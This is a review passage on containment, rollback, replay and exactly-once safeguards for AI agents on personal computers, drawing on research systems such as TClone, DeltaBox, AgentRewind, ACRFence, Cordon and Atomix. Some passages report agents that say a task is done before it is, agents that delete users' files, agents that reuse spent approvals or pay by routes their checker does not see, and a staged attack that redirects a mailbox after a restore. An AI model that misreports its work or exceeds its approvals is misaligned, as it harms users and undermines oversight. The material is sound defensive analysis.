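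Casheekar and Tangirala propose a remedy called an open-effects record, which lists every operation that may still be running or may still affect another run. Each entry has an identifier, such as a job or transaction number, that the tester can use to check in the system itself what happened to the operation. A confirmation that a service has accepted a request doesn't count as completion. The software that fills in the list may miss operations, so an empty list doesn't prove that none are still open.

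Such a list might be even more useful on a personal computer, where no tester comes back later to check. If an agent reports "done" when an upload has only started, the user may close the laptop before it finishes. Delays can also hide damage. If an agent deletes a file from a synchronised folder, the cloud copy may survive for another minute, and a side-effect check during that minute would find the file intact.

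Casheekar and Tangirala point out that waiting for a final result can allow harm, while cancelling changes the outcome. A tester with simulated services can safely wait to see what an unwanted deletion destroys, but on a real computer it makes more sense to cancel first, even if nobody then learns how much the agent would have deleted.

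## Tests of sandboxes, snapshots and rollback

A user who can't cancel an unwanted action in time depends on protection set up before the agent started. Such protection can offer three separate guarantees:

- Confinement limits what the agent can reach.
- Restoration lets the user put back what the agent changed.
- Fidelity is how closely the protected copy the agent works in resembles the user's own machine.

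An empty virtual machine is strong on the first two and weak on the third. A backup drive can restore the computer's state but does not confine the agent.

### Confinement against fidelity

Suppose the user copies the Downloads folder into a virtual machine and has the agent tidy it there. A symbolic link in the folder is now broken because its target was not copied. If the agent writes a clean-up script that follows links, the script runs without harm and the user sees a tidy folder. On the real machine, the same script would empty the linked folder. The user can prevent this by copying the linked folders too. But the agent also needs the mail account to send its report, and if the copy contains a working login, the agent can send real email from it.

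Confining the agent on the real machine avoids the copying, but the agent can still damage whatever it has permission to change. The Windows agent workspace gives an agent its own account and lets it read and write six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Most people keep the files they would miss in these folders. The user can choose for each agent whether to allow access always, on request or never, but each choice covers all six folders, so an agent allowed to tidy Downloads can also change the photos in Pictures.

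Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced a preview of Execution Containers, which allow finer limits. A developer lists the files and network destinations an agent may use, and Windows enforces the list. The containers became generally available in October (Millward, *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, 2026). The announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The agent can change the site's code and read the production server's settings, but Windows blocks any attempt to change those settings.

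A rule like this could have prevented the loss of the 48,218 project files described earlier. The job required reading the live project and writing only to its mirror. With those permissions, the deletions that passed through the junctions would have failed, provided that the system checked each file's actual location and not just its path. The rule would have worked without anyone knowing about the 614 links, but someone has to know which folders a job needs, and a person who asks an agent to free up disk space usually can't list them.

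In *TClone*, Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026) measured how much access desktop work requires. The OSWorld machine gave programs access to more than 400 system calls (requests to the kernel) and over 100,000 files. People and agents doing the same tasks used about a quarter of the calls and a tiny fraction of the files. This suggests that tight limits on access would leave most tasks unaffected, at least on a test machine with few personal files.

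The TClone system builds its list of permitted files and calls by recording people as they use each application. The recordings are incomplete because agents also run Python scripts and automation tools that people don't use. Installing software and changing system settings needed separate rules because these tasks touch files all over the disk.

### What each method saves

Restoring a machine in use requires both its files and the memory of its running programs. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares how existing methods handle both. The table also includes the paper's measurement of CRIU, a Linux tool that saves running programs to disk and resumes them from there.

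| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Files | Running programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git working copy | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s | Yes | No |
| Copy of the folder | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s | Yes | No |
| Docker image and restart | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s | Yes | No |
| File-system snapshot (Btrfs or LVM) | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s | Yes | No |
| Firecracker virtual machine snapshot | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s | No | Yes |
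| CRIU with a separate file copy | 0.57 s | 0.61 s | Yes | Yes |
| CubeSandbox virtual machine | 0.84 s | 0.64 s | Yes | Yes |
| E2B virtual machine | 1.07 s | 0.42 s | Yes | Yes |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s | Yes | Yes |

The ranges are rough. The last four rows are averages from the same set of programming tasks on a 96-core server, so only those rows are directly comparable with each other.

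The "Yes" for Git applies only to files that Git has recorded. A Git reset does not bring back a settings file that the project tells Git to ignore. A file-system snapshot covers every file on the volume, and it is fast because it keeps the old blocks in place and copies nothing until a program changes them. Firecracker, a lightweight virtual machine program, saves the machine's memory but not its disk, which has to be copied separately. CubeSandbox and E2B, two sandbox systems for agents, save memory and disk together.

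A method that restores only the files, or only the memory of running programs, can leave the computer in a state it was never in. Suppose an agent has entered wrong figures in an open spreadsheet and saved it. If the user restores yesterday's file while the spreadsheet program keeps running, the program still holds the wrong figures in memory, and its next automatic save may write them back. Conversely, a program restored to yesterday's memory may look for a file where it was yesterday, although the agent has since moved it.

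Dong, Du and colleagues found this problem in common coding agents, which reset the project with Git but leave a helper program running. Restarting the agent and repeating all its earlier actions can rebuild the right memory, but in their tests this took 14.2 seconds per restore, and copying files accounted for only 4% of that time.

DeltaBox saves the files and the memory of the agent's process at the same moment, after the agent has finished an action. It makes the current layer of files read-only and puts an empty writable layer on top, so it can roll back by switching to an older stack of layers. It also keeps a frozen copy of the process and restores the memory by starting a new process from that copy, which continues only after the files have been switched. This is fast because little changes between steps, on average 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of the file data.

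Faster saving makes it practical to save more often. A user who saves only once, before the task, has to give up all of the agent's good work to undo one mistake. GPT-6 Astra takes 43 rounds per task on *OSWorld 2.0*, so saving after every round would add about 46 seconds per task at E2B's speed and half a second at DeltaBox's. In searches where an agent tries many solutions and keeps going back, Dong, Du and colleagues found that saving and restoring took 39% to 51% of the total time with the existing systems and 1% to 2% with DeltaBox.

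However, DeltaBox saves only one project folder and the agent's own processes, not a whole desktop. It doesn't protect kernel state or files elsewhere in the virtual machine, so a stray `rm -rf ~/` could still delete files that a rollback wouldn't restore. It also doesn't undo changes on remote servers, where reversing a database write requires the service's cooperation.

### TClone, step by step

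Huang and colleagues designed TClone to copy an entire desktop while someone is using it. The user's own programs run inside a Linux container, and the agent gets a copy of that container. TClone makes and uses the copy like this:

1. It briefly freezes the user's programs and records which program started which, what files they have open and where each one was in its work. It copies no memory contents during the freeze, so a larger memory or disk doesn't make the pause longer.
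2. It rebuilds the process structure in a new container. Linux's own `fork` command copies a single process and makes the copy a child of the original. If TClone simply forked each of a browser's processes, the copies would belong to the originals and not to one another. It therefore recreates the whole family tree with the same process numbers.
3. It lets both containers use the same physical memory until one of them writes to it. The kernel then gives the writer a private copy of that page, a small block of memory. Screen buffers are an exception, because they change so often that sharing them would save nothing. A background program writes the saved state to disk while both desktops carry on.
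4. It gives the new container its own writable view of the files. Unchanged files stay shared on the disk and also in memory, where ordinary file-system snapshots would hold two copies.
5. It runs the display inside the container, so the agent has its own windows, pointer and clipboard. If the display ran outside, restoring the container would bring back the programs but not the windows that go with them.
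6. It rebuilds connections between programs in the container and closes those to the outside. A remote server can't treat two copies as the same client, so each copy has to connect again.
7. When the agent has finished, TClone either replaces the user's desktop with the agent's copy or merges selected changes into it. If the agent failed, TClone discards the copy.

The sixth step is also a good place to apply the rule that output should wait until nobody will want to undo the work that produced it. A copy can run with restricted network access, hold back outgoing actions or require approval for them. Huang and colleagues state that TClone does not commit, merge or roll back external effects such as emails and online payments.

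They tested it on about 600 tasks, including OSWorld's, using a desktop PC with an Intel Core i5-13400 processor and 32 GB of memory. Whole tasks ran up to 1.9 times as fast as with KVM, Linux's built-in virtual machine system, and up to 1.5 times as fast as with CRIU. Making the copies was up to 4.9 times as fast as with KVM and up to 3.4 times as fast as with CRIU.

How much a user would gain depends on how often the agent copies the desktop. If copying takes a share f of the original task time and becomes k times as fast, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

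1 / (1 − f + f/k)

If the maximum speed-ups of 4.9 for copying and 1.9 for the whole task come from the same tasks, copying took about 60% of the time with KVM. The agents in these tests copied the desktop often to try several approaches. For an agent that spends 10% of its time on copying, the same improvement would speed up the task by a factor of only 1.09.

Memory also limits the number of copies. With 16 copies at once, TClone needed about 9 GB of memory and 10 seconds, compared with 14 GB and more than 50 seconds for CRIU. Two or three copies would be practical on an ordinary laptop running Linux.

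TClone needs a modified Linux kernel and a user who already does all their work inside its container, which seriously limits its fidelity for anyone else. For a user who meets those conditions, the agent's copy is very close to the original, including half-typed text and open tabs. Someone with a Windows laptop would first have to move their files, programs and logins into the container, and the agent's copy would lack anything they left behind.

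### Merging when the user has kept working

Replacing the user's desktop with the agent's copy is safe only if the user has done nothing since the copy was made. Otherwise that work is lost, as it would be after restoring an old snapshot. TClone can therefore merge files instead. The standard method compares three versions of each file: the one at the moment of copying (b), the one on the user's desktop (u) and the one on the agent's (a).

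- If u = b, only the agent may have changed the file, so the merge takes a.
- If a = b, only the user changed it, so the merge takes u.
- If both changed it in different ways, there is a conflict, and a program or person has to combine the two versions.

This works well for program code, where most changes are to separate lines of plain text, but less well for what people keep on a personal computer.

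| What the user did | What the agent did | Result of the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Corrected the budget | Takes the correction |
| Added a page to a draft | Deleted the draft as a duplicate | Conflict |
| Made a spreadsheet that reads last year's invoices | Moved the invoices to another folder | No conflict, but the spreadsheet can't find them |
| Left the mail program open | Left its copy of the mail program open | Conflict in the mail database, though nobody edited anything |

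The spreadsheet case is the most dangerous because the merge reports success. Each file is correct on its own, and the damage appears only when the user next opens the spreadsheet. The mail program causes the opposite problem. Like browsers and photo libraries, it keeps its data in a database that changes constantly, so nearly every long task would end in conflicts that the user can't judge.

TClone can replace an open program's memory with the memory of the agent's copy. If the user has typed two paragraphs into a word processor while the agent worked in its copy, and hasn't saved them, the replacement erases them. Nobody has a general method for combining the memories of two running programs, because each program arranges its memory in its own way.

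Huang and colleagues propose handling conflicts and sensitive folders with rules or human approval. Human approval has the same problem as confirmation prompts, because a user facing eighty conflicts may well accept them all. Dong, Du and colleagues describe another file system for agents, BranchFS, which avoids merging by accepting whichever copy finishes first. That suits several agents competing on one task, but a person at work saves changes all day, so the agent's copy would almost always be out of date.

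It might be better to apply the agent's actions to the current desktop as conditional operations, for example moving an invoice only if it hasn't changed since the copy. That requires recording actions like "move this invoice" rather than just clicks. The tests of TClone measured time and memory, so they don't show how often its merges would lose work.

### Agents that choose when to go back

Ding and colleagues found rollback in only 27 of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, even though they had deliberately searched for it. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeds after state has been corrupted, or what resources it requires. The 27 is an estimate, because in a sample, two reviewers agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as including rollback. The count includes undoing a stored fact, reversing a half-finished job and reversing an outside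 effect such as a payment, the last of which is even rarer.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured recovery in *AgentRewind*. Their system saves the conversation and the files in the agent's work folder each time the model makes a decision. A stuck agent can pick an earlier point and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and the conversation to that point and adds the note, so the agent can avoid the same mistake.

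They tested it on 82 long engineering tasks with 640 requirements in total. After each submission, the test software told the agent the first requirement it had failed. GPT-5.4 solved 62.2% of the tasks when it could only carry on, and 87.8% when it could go back. The researchers also took 50 runs that had ended in repeated failure and continued each one in both ways. Four (8%) succeeded when the agent carried on, and 15 (30%) when it went back. With so few successes, the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

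One task shows why rollback is useful. The agent had to repair a library that reads astronomical images and list a set of files, including six deliberately damaged test files that it had to leave unchanged. In every run described, the weaker GPT-5.4 mini either started the listing program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones, or failed in some other way. An agent that carried on made new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals, which no longer existed. An agent that restarted from the beginning recovered the originals but lost its finished repairs, and it failed in 26 attempts. The agent with rollback returned to the moment just before the listing, kept the repairs and completed the task.

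The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No going back | 62.2% |
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Conversation restored, files left as they were | 43.9% |
| Files restored, conversation left as it was | 65.9% |
| Both restored, but no note | 51.2% |

Restoring only the conversation was worse than not going back. The agent then continues from a record that lacks its later changes, which are still on the disk. This fits the failures that Bang and colleagues saw when agents received a false note that the screen had been restored. Small differences in the table may be noise, because only 75% of the combinations of task, method and model in the main comparison had the same verdict in all three runs.

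The size of the benefit depends on the tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing test of command-line work, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. The engineering tasks contain many operations that are hard to reverse, such as rewriting a project's Git history, although each task can be solved without going back. The agents also had software that alerted them when they failed. On a personal computer, an agent that deletes the wrong photos usually gets no such alert, so it has no reason to go back.

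Zhuang and colleagues restore only the work folder. Network requests, changes at outside services and the state of running programs remain as they are.

### What products save

Claude Code has a similar function, which lets the user go back to the state before any of their recent prompts. It keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them after about 30 days. But it saves far less than the research systems do, as Anthropic documents:

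| Change | Does going back undo it? |
|---|---|
| Edit made with Claude's file-editing tools | Yes |
| Change made by a shell command | No |
| Edit by a subagent, a helper that Claude starts for part of a job | Usually not |
| Edit by the user or another session | Usually not |
| Edit to a file reached through a symbolic or hard link | No, and a warning gives the number of skipped files |

In the incident reports, Claude Code accidentally deleted home folders, worktrees and the project behind the junctions, all through commands or scripts. This function does not track changes made by shell commands, so it would not have restored those files. *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes the same limit in Anthropic's developer toolkit, which tracks only changes made through three editing tools. Anthropic advises users to keep using Git for permanent history.

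The menu also lets the user restore the conversation and keep the current files. This is useful for rephrasing a request, but it creates the mismatch between conversation and files that produced very poor results in the test of AgentRewind. The mismatch can arise even when the user restores both, if the agent changed some of the files with shell commands. The user can then tell the agent to inspect the folder again before it continues.

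Checkpoints could cover more than a project's files. Dong, Du and colleagues wrote about 2,200 lines of code to connect DeltaBox to OpenAI's Codex, which runs code in a sandboxed workspace. After each action, the connection saves the project's files, the agent's threads and any tools still running. It is a research prototype, not a feature of Codex.

For the Windows agent workspace, Microsoft also calls for logs of what the agent did. A user can see from a log which photos the agent deleted from Pictures, but needs a copy to get them back. Execution Containers limit what an agent can do, but they also don't keep old versions of the files it may change.

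### Backups

Ordinary backups fill part of this gap because they don't depend on which tool changed a file. A program that copies every changed file once an hour saves changes made by shell commands as well as by edits. If the agent's mistake comes at a random moment, the user loses half an hour of work on average.

The user also has to notice the damage before the backup deletes its old versions, as Davidov did with his family photos. If the agent overwrites a tax return with last year's version, the user may not find out for eleven months, and a service that keeps old versions for 30 days won't help.

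Tools for repairing Windows don't necessarily solve this problem. *Fixing a broken Windows 11 PC just got easier* (Endicott, 2026) describes a new Microsoft tool that rolls back the entire system without erasing personal files. This is what a user wants after a faulty update, but after a mistaken deletion the user needs the missing files back, and preserving existing files doesn't guarantee that.

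A backup protects the user much less if the agent can delete it too. Let p be the probability that a job destroys the original files and q the probability that the same mistake also destroys the backup. The user permanently loses the files with probability p · q. If p is 0.1% and q is 1%, one job in 100,000 causes permanent loss. If the backup is on a connected drive and the agent deletes everything it can write to, q may be 90%, which raises the risk to about one in 1,100. These numbers are invented, but PocketOS lost its database and its backups to a single request, so q can be close to 1.

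Buying a second drive doesn't lower q unless the agent lacks permission to change it. There are several ways to arrange that:

- The user can unplug the drive between backups. An agent can then damage it only while it is connected.
- A second computer can fetch the files. The user's laptop then needs no password for the backup, so an agent searching the laptop can't find one.
- Some storage services issue keys that can add data but not delete it, or refuse all deletions until a fixed date. The key that can change these settings has to be kept off the laptop.

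A separate account for the agent protects a backup only if the drive's permissions exclude that account. Microsoft notes that agent accounts can open any folder that all authenticated users can open. When Windows formats a second drive with its usual NTFS settings, it normally lets all authenticated users change files there, so the agent may be able to change a backup copied to that drive by hand. exFAT, a common format for external drives, has no file permissions. The user can check whether a backup is protected by putting a worthless file next to it and asking the agent to delete that file.

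## Tests of replay and of retrying after a restore

After an agent has done damage, an engineer may replay the run to find the cause, or software may restore the agent to a saved point and let it try again. A replay feeds the agent its recorded inputs and has no new effects on the outside world. After a restore, the agent runs live, so any payment or email it sends is real.

### Recording every unpredictable input

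A recorder can reproduce a run exactly from just the starting state and a log of every unpredictable event, as in the crash-recovery systems that Elnozahy and colleagues surveyed. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes how rr, a free tool that began at Mozilla, does this for Linux programs. It logs the result of every system call, such as the contents of a file or a reply from the network. It also logs the exact point at which each interruption arrived and runs only one thread at a time, so that threads can't race each other for the same memory. Recording and replay took less than twice the normal time on programs that do little in parallel.

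Other recorders capture a whole virtual machine, including the operating system. O'Callahan and colleagues consider this too cumbersome for developers who care about a single program.

When the replayed program reaches a system call, rr skips the call and copies in the recorded result, so it doesn't carry out any file operations. If a script erased a home folder, an engineer could replay it as often as necessary without losing more files, and stop at the line that set a variable to the wrong path.

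If the agent's model runs on a company's servers, its answers reach the computer over the network, so the recorder logs them like any other input. The replay then shows which answer contained the fatal command, but not why the model produced it.

### No recorded answer to a new action

Suppose an agent's script deletes an old copy of a project on Linux, and the folder `data` inside the copy is a link to the live project. The log might contain these entries:

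1. List `old/data/`: it contains `prices.csv`.
2. Delete `old/data/prices.csv`: success.

A replay reproduces the loss exactly, but it can't show whether the agent would have stopped if it had first checked where `data` led. The agent never made that request, so the log has no result for it. Moving on to the log's second entry would assume that the agent deletes the file anyway, which is what the test is meant to find out. The test therefore requires restoring the machine to its earlier state and letting the agent run live from there. A snapshot can restore the disk, but not a bank's records or what a colleague knew before reading an email.

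*Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a procedure for rerunning a system of several cooperating agents with a change. The software restarts the system and returns recorded results up to the point of the change, checking each request against the log and stopping at any mismatch. From the change onward, everything runs live. The method requires outside state to be reset, isolated or restored first.

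To test how quickly a log stops being useful, Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, took recorded runs of coding agents, rebuilt the environment as it was partway through each run, and let either the same model or a different one continue from there. The rebuilding worked almost perfectly, since 99.99% of 11,702 repeated commands returned the same exit code as before. The table gives results for continuations that began 30% and 70% of the way through a run. A recorded action counts as still valid if it came before the first difference between the recorded run and the continuation.

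| Original model | Continuing model | Runs that differed (30%, 70%) | Recorded actions still valid (30%, 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 95.5%, 90.1% | 27.3%, 62.7% |
| Small | Large | 100%, 98.9% | 3.2%, 34.4% |
| Large | Large | 53.3%, 50.0% | 73.8%, 85.8% |
| Large | Small | 97.8%, 83.3% | 8.0%, 39.4% |

The log was nearly worthless after an early change of model. Gonuguntla also used the logs to predict whether a run would succeed after the change. Both runs predicted to succeed failed, and the predictions missed all three runs that did succeed. There were only five such cases because both models were weak and solved at most 3% of the tasks. The experiment is much better evidence about the paths agents take than about whether they succeed.

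Runs of web agents also diverge quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action that an agent had chosen at its first step. At the next step, the original and altered runs had the same action in only 28% of pairs.

Even an unchanged model often takes a different path when rerun, so a single rerun can't show whether a change would have prevented an accident. Suppose three of ten reruns without the change end in a deletion, and none of ten reruns with it do. If the change had no effect, all three deletions would fall in the group without it about one time in ten.

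### Using an old run to guide a new one

Replay can also make an agent more predictable. *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) introduced AgentRR, which Zheng and colleagues cite as a use of record and replay to improve reliability. An agent that has filed an expense claim correctly can reuse what it recorded instead of working out every step again.

Replay depends on the computer being in the same state as when the run was recorded. The blind script that repeated recorded clicks did well on OSWorld because the test restored the same desktop every time, and poorly on phones whose contents varied. On a used computer, the expense form may have a new field, or yesterday's run may already have submitted the claim. Recording the run as higher-level steps helps when the form changes, because the agent can still follow "enter the total" after a layout change that would break a click at fixed coordinates.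 It doesn't help if the claim has already been submitted, so the agent has to check for that before it starts. Zheng and colleagues point out that work of this kind doesn't deal with irreversible external effects.

### Why a restored agent does something else

Part of the reason is that computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server that processes many users' requests together may change the order from one moment to the next. If two words are almost equally likely to come next, the rounding can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word. In Gonuguntla's experiment, both models ran at the setting meant to remove randomness, but the small one still departed from its earlier run over 90% of the time and the large one about half the time. The models also stored their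 numbers in different compressed formats, so the gap between them may have little to do with size.

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often such differences matter. They ran 347 tasks on each of five systems that save an agent's progress, restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run, and repeated what followed three times. In 67.7% of the 1,735 runs, the agent did something different that could change the task's outcome. If one differing attempt out of three was enough to count, a single retry would differ in between 31% and 68% of cases.

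An identical request can have a different effect after a restore. In one of Wu and colleagues' demonstrations, the coding agent Cline set up a forwarding rule on a disposable test mailbox, then switched to the user's real mailbox to look something up. After a failure, the user restored the task to the point just before Cline created the rule. The restore didn't affect the mail service, which still had the real mailbox selected. When Cline sent the same request again, the real mailbox began forwarding its owner's email. Wu and colleagues staged this as an attack by a malicious service, but an ordinary crash at the same moment could have the same effect.

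### A 500-dollar transfer that happens twice

The main example in Zheng and colleagues' *ACRFence* needs only one unlucky crash:

1. The software saves a checkpoint. The agent then generates a random reference number and transfers $500 to Bob.
2. The bank pays. The agent asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt, and a malformed reply makes the agent crash.
3. The software restores the checkpoint, in which the transfer hasn't happened yet.
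4. The agent makes the transfer again, with a new reference number.
5. The bank looks for that number among earlier transfers, doesn't find it, and pays. Bob now has $1,000.

The bank does check for duplicates, but it recognises them only by the reference number. Both transfers look normal in its records.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether an agent repeats a payment after a restore, using a simulated bank and Claude Code's restore function, with the open model Qwen3-32B in place of Claude. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. With only 10 trials, the true rate could be as low as about 69%, and the researchers placed the checkpoint just before the transfer, where it does the most harm. The result shows that a restore can cause a double payment, but it doesn't measure how often this happens to real users. A more careful agent might check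 the account's recent transfers before paying.

Another test used single-use approvals. After a restore, the agent again held a manager's approval that it had already used. It could use the approval again in both trials where the simulated service kept no list of used approvals, but the service rejected every attempt when it kept such a list.

Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks, which are software kits for building and running agents, and list at least 45 reported issues involving similar faults. CrewAI resent emails, retries in n8n led to repeated charges, and Claude Code ran a tool a second time after the user had approved it. None of the 12 guarantees that an action takes effect exactly once. The issue counts can't be used to rank the frameworks, since popular ones attract more bug reports.

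### Saving before or after the action

The software can't prevent both repeated and skipped payments just by choosing when to save its progress. If it saves after the payment, a crash in between leaves no record of the payment, and the restored agent pays again. If it saves before the payment, a crash in between leaves a record of a payment that never happened, and the restored agent skips it.

Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows with payments, messages and changes to online resources, and forced a failure between the action and the save. Acting before saving led to a repeated action in 90 workflows, and saving first led to a skipped action in 93. These rates apply only when a failure falls in that gap. If, to use invented figures, the gap lasts two seconds and the agent crashes once in ten hours of work, about one action in 18,000 would be affected. The risk is higher when someone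 can trigger the crash deliberately, as Bob could. A user who deliberately goes back to a point before a payment always creates a mismatch, because the payment has happened but the restored state has no record of it.

Closing the gap takes some help from the service on the other side:

| Remedy | What the outside service has to do | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotency key | Remember each key and recognise a repeat | The action happens again |
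| Returning the recorded response | Let callers look up a request whose answer got lost | Nobody knows whether to retry |
| Holding actions back | Accept several actions as a unit, or reserve first and confirm later | Some go through and others fail |
| Formal check before resuming | Report whether an authorised request took effect | The record and the service can disagree |

### Idempotency keys

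An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. An idempotency key is a unique label that the caller attaches to a request. The service carries out the request and stores the key with its response. When the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored response without carrying out the request again.

The reference number in the transfer to Bob was such a key, and it failed because the agent made a new one. The harness should therefore create the key and store it where the restore doesn't affect it, or derive it from a value that stays the same, such as an invoice number.

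A badly chosen key can make things worse. Suppose an agent has to pay invoices A and B, for $500 each, and the harness numbers the requests in order, using the keys "payment 1" and "payment 2". The agent pays A and crashes. After the restore, it happens to start with B. The bank has already seen "payment 1", so it returns A's receipt and pays nothing. The agent then pays A again as "payment 2". A has now received $1,000 and B nothing, though the agent holds two receipts. A bank that compares the details of requests with the same key would reject the request to pay B instead of returning A's receipt. A key based on the invoice number would avoid the problem.

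Ordinary email has no dependable equivalent of an idempotency key, so a message sent twice usually arrives twice. An agent that clicks "Pay" on a website normally can't attach a key either. The page's code may create one, but it probably creates a different one each time the page loads.

### Returning the recorded response

Another remedy is to keep a log of external actions outside the saved state and put a program between the agent and its tools. When the restored agent asks for the transfer again, this program finds the first transfer in the log and returns the bank's original receipt instead of sending the bank a second request.

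This works without the bank's help if the program logged the bank's answer before the crash. If the log contains a request but no answer, the money may or may not have moved. The program then has to ask the bank whether the request with that reference number went through. If the bank offers no way to ask, a person has to find out.

The program also has to decide whether two requests are the same. Exact matching fails because the reference number has changed. Zheng and colleagues propose having a second language model compare the requests by recipient and amount, ignoring details like reference numbers. If the requests mean the same thing, the program gives the agent the old answer. If they differ, it blocks the new one until the agent explicitly starts a separate branch of the task. The agent also gets a warning if it is about to use a spent approval.

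Zheng and colleagues did not implement this fix, so its error rate is unknown. They acknowledge that the second model may misjudge requests or be deliberately deceived. If a landlord sends two identical bills for two flats, the model might mistake the second payment for a repeat of the first and leave the second bill unpaid.

### Holding actions until the task is checked

Both remedies above deal with actions that have already gone out. Cordon and Atomix instead hold back some actions until the task has passed a check, which is one way to handle the output commit problem.

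*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent's file changes in a separate copy of the workspace and holds messages and other external actions in an outbox. It tracks which results each action depends on. In one example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises it and prepares a message to a team chat. Each step looks harmless alone, but the tracked dependencies show that the message draws on a secret. When the task is complete, Cordon checks all the file changes and external actions against a policy, then either applies the changes and releases the external actions or discards everything.

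The researchers wrote 45 workflows that each lead to a harmful action. Without protection, all 45 did harm. Rules modelled on existing defences stopped 14 and detected another 5 too late, while Cordon stopped all 45. But the workflows contain the kinds of harm that Cordon's policies describe, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle mistakes nobody anticipated. For example, Cordon caught mass deletions because the number of files exceeded a limit. Such a limit would have stopped the script that followed junctions into a live project, but it might also have stopped a correct version of that script, which had 7,332 files to delete.

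With every request approved, Cordon increased the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, and agents did about as well as before on two ordinary benchmarks. Cordon copies the working folder before running a command, so the wait grows with the size of the folder. If Cordon itself crashes after sending a message, it resends the message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it leaves the case for a person to review.

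*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) handles actions differently depending on whether they can be reversed, because holding back every action would block any task that needs an answer from outside. When an agent books a trip, Atomix makes the hotel and flight reservations immediately, so the agent gets real confirmations. It holds the confirmation email and tells the agent that the message is queued. If the flight falls through, Atomix cancels the reservations in reverse order, as in a saga, and deletes the email.

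The test used a real mail and web-message receiver. In each of 500 trials, the task failed for one of five reasons, such as a timeout or outdated information, so the message should not have gone out.

| Method | Messages sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly listed as reversible | 300 |
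| Atomix | 0 |

Every method also delivered all 500 messages that should have gone out. Compensating afterwards failed for four of the five reasons, and restoring failed for two, so the totals depend on which reasons the researchers included, not on how often mistakes happen in use. Two older methods also sent nothing by mistake, but they needed more code for each tool. The fourth row matters most in practice, because somebody has to correctly list which actions can be reversed.

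A tester who looked only at success rates on whole tasks would miss this difference. Restoring with a retry had sent 200 unwanted messages in the other test, but on seven OSWorld tasks in which 10% of the agent's actions failed at random, it finished 62% cleanly, compared with 63% for Atomix and 3% for no protection.

Atomix needs nothing from the outside service until it releases an action. But a task that ends with several irreversible actions can fail partway through them. If the mail server accepts one email and rejects the next, for example, Atomix can't call back the first. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that only the services can solve this, by letting a caller reserve every action first and then confirm them together. Mail servers and most web services don't offer that.

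Atomix also repeats a task's work if information the task relied on has since changed, but it detects only changes made through Atomix. If the user edits the price list by hand while an offer waits in the queue, the offer can still go out with the old price.

Classification is harder still for an agent that works through the screen. The software can easily hold back a call to a tool named "send email", but it receives a click on the Send button as a pair of coordinates and must work out what is at that point before deciding whether to delay the click.

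### Formal checks on resuming and merging

Developers can also define exactly what a restore must guarantee and then prove that a design meets it. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) sets out six rules, including that each action takes effect at most once and that each approval is valid for only one continuation. Khan used a program to check every reachable state of a simplified model of a framework, about 7.4 million states in the largest version.

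He then tested five real frameworks against the rules, mostly with scripted steps instead of a language model, so that any differences came from the frameworks. According to its documentation, CrewAI resumes without repeating completed work, but it repeated some. LangGraph reran a finished step after a crash, but not after a pause for a person's approval. The worst results came when several processes answered the same pending approval at once. In 36 of 40 configurations, every process carried out the approved action. A user might cause this by approving a payment on a phone and a laptop at the same time. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before acting, and with it only one process carried out the action.

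Khan's proofs cover the model and the core of the repair, but not the rest of the software or anything outside the framework. If a payment goes through but the bank's confirmation is lost, the payment counts as made under his rules, and paying again would break them. But the framework may have no record of the payment, so a safe retry still needs an idempotency key that the bank recognises.

Merging is harder to check than resuming, because two branches can each be acceptable and still conflict. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase and authorises payment to supplier R. It then goes back to the checkpoint to look at supplier L, and asks to merge that branch into the main task. The restored files have no record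 of the approval or payment, so the agent might ask for approval again or pay L as well.

Their checker relies on a separate record that the agent can't change. The checker lists every way the task could still finish within the school's rules, then removes any that would rule out a result the school still requires. The agent may continue only in the ways that remain. If none remain, the checker refuses the merge and returns a proof that no safe way exists. The researchers verified the central parts of their argument in the proof-checking language Lean and ran 19 tests of the program.

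The record has to show which requests refer to the same purchase. Zheng, Song and colleagues prove that two records with identical requests and approvals can require opposite decisions if the requests are linked differently, so the checker can't infer the links from the wording. Someone also has to write down the rules and possible steps in advance, which is realistic for a school's purchasing department but not for an open-ended task like "sort out my inbox". An authorisation in the record doesn't prove that the supplier received the money, so the outcome of a lost request still has to be confirmed with the supplier.

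Finally, every action has to pass through the checker. An agent with an approved payment tool might still be able to open the bank's website and click "Pay". That payment would be missing from the record, so the checker could approve a duplicate.
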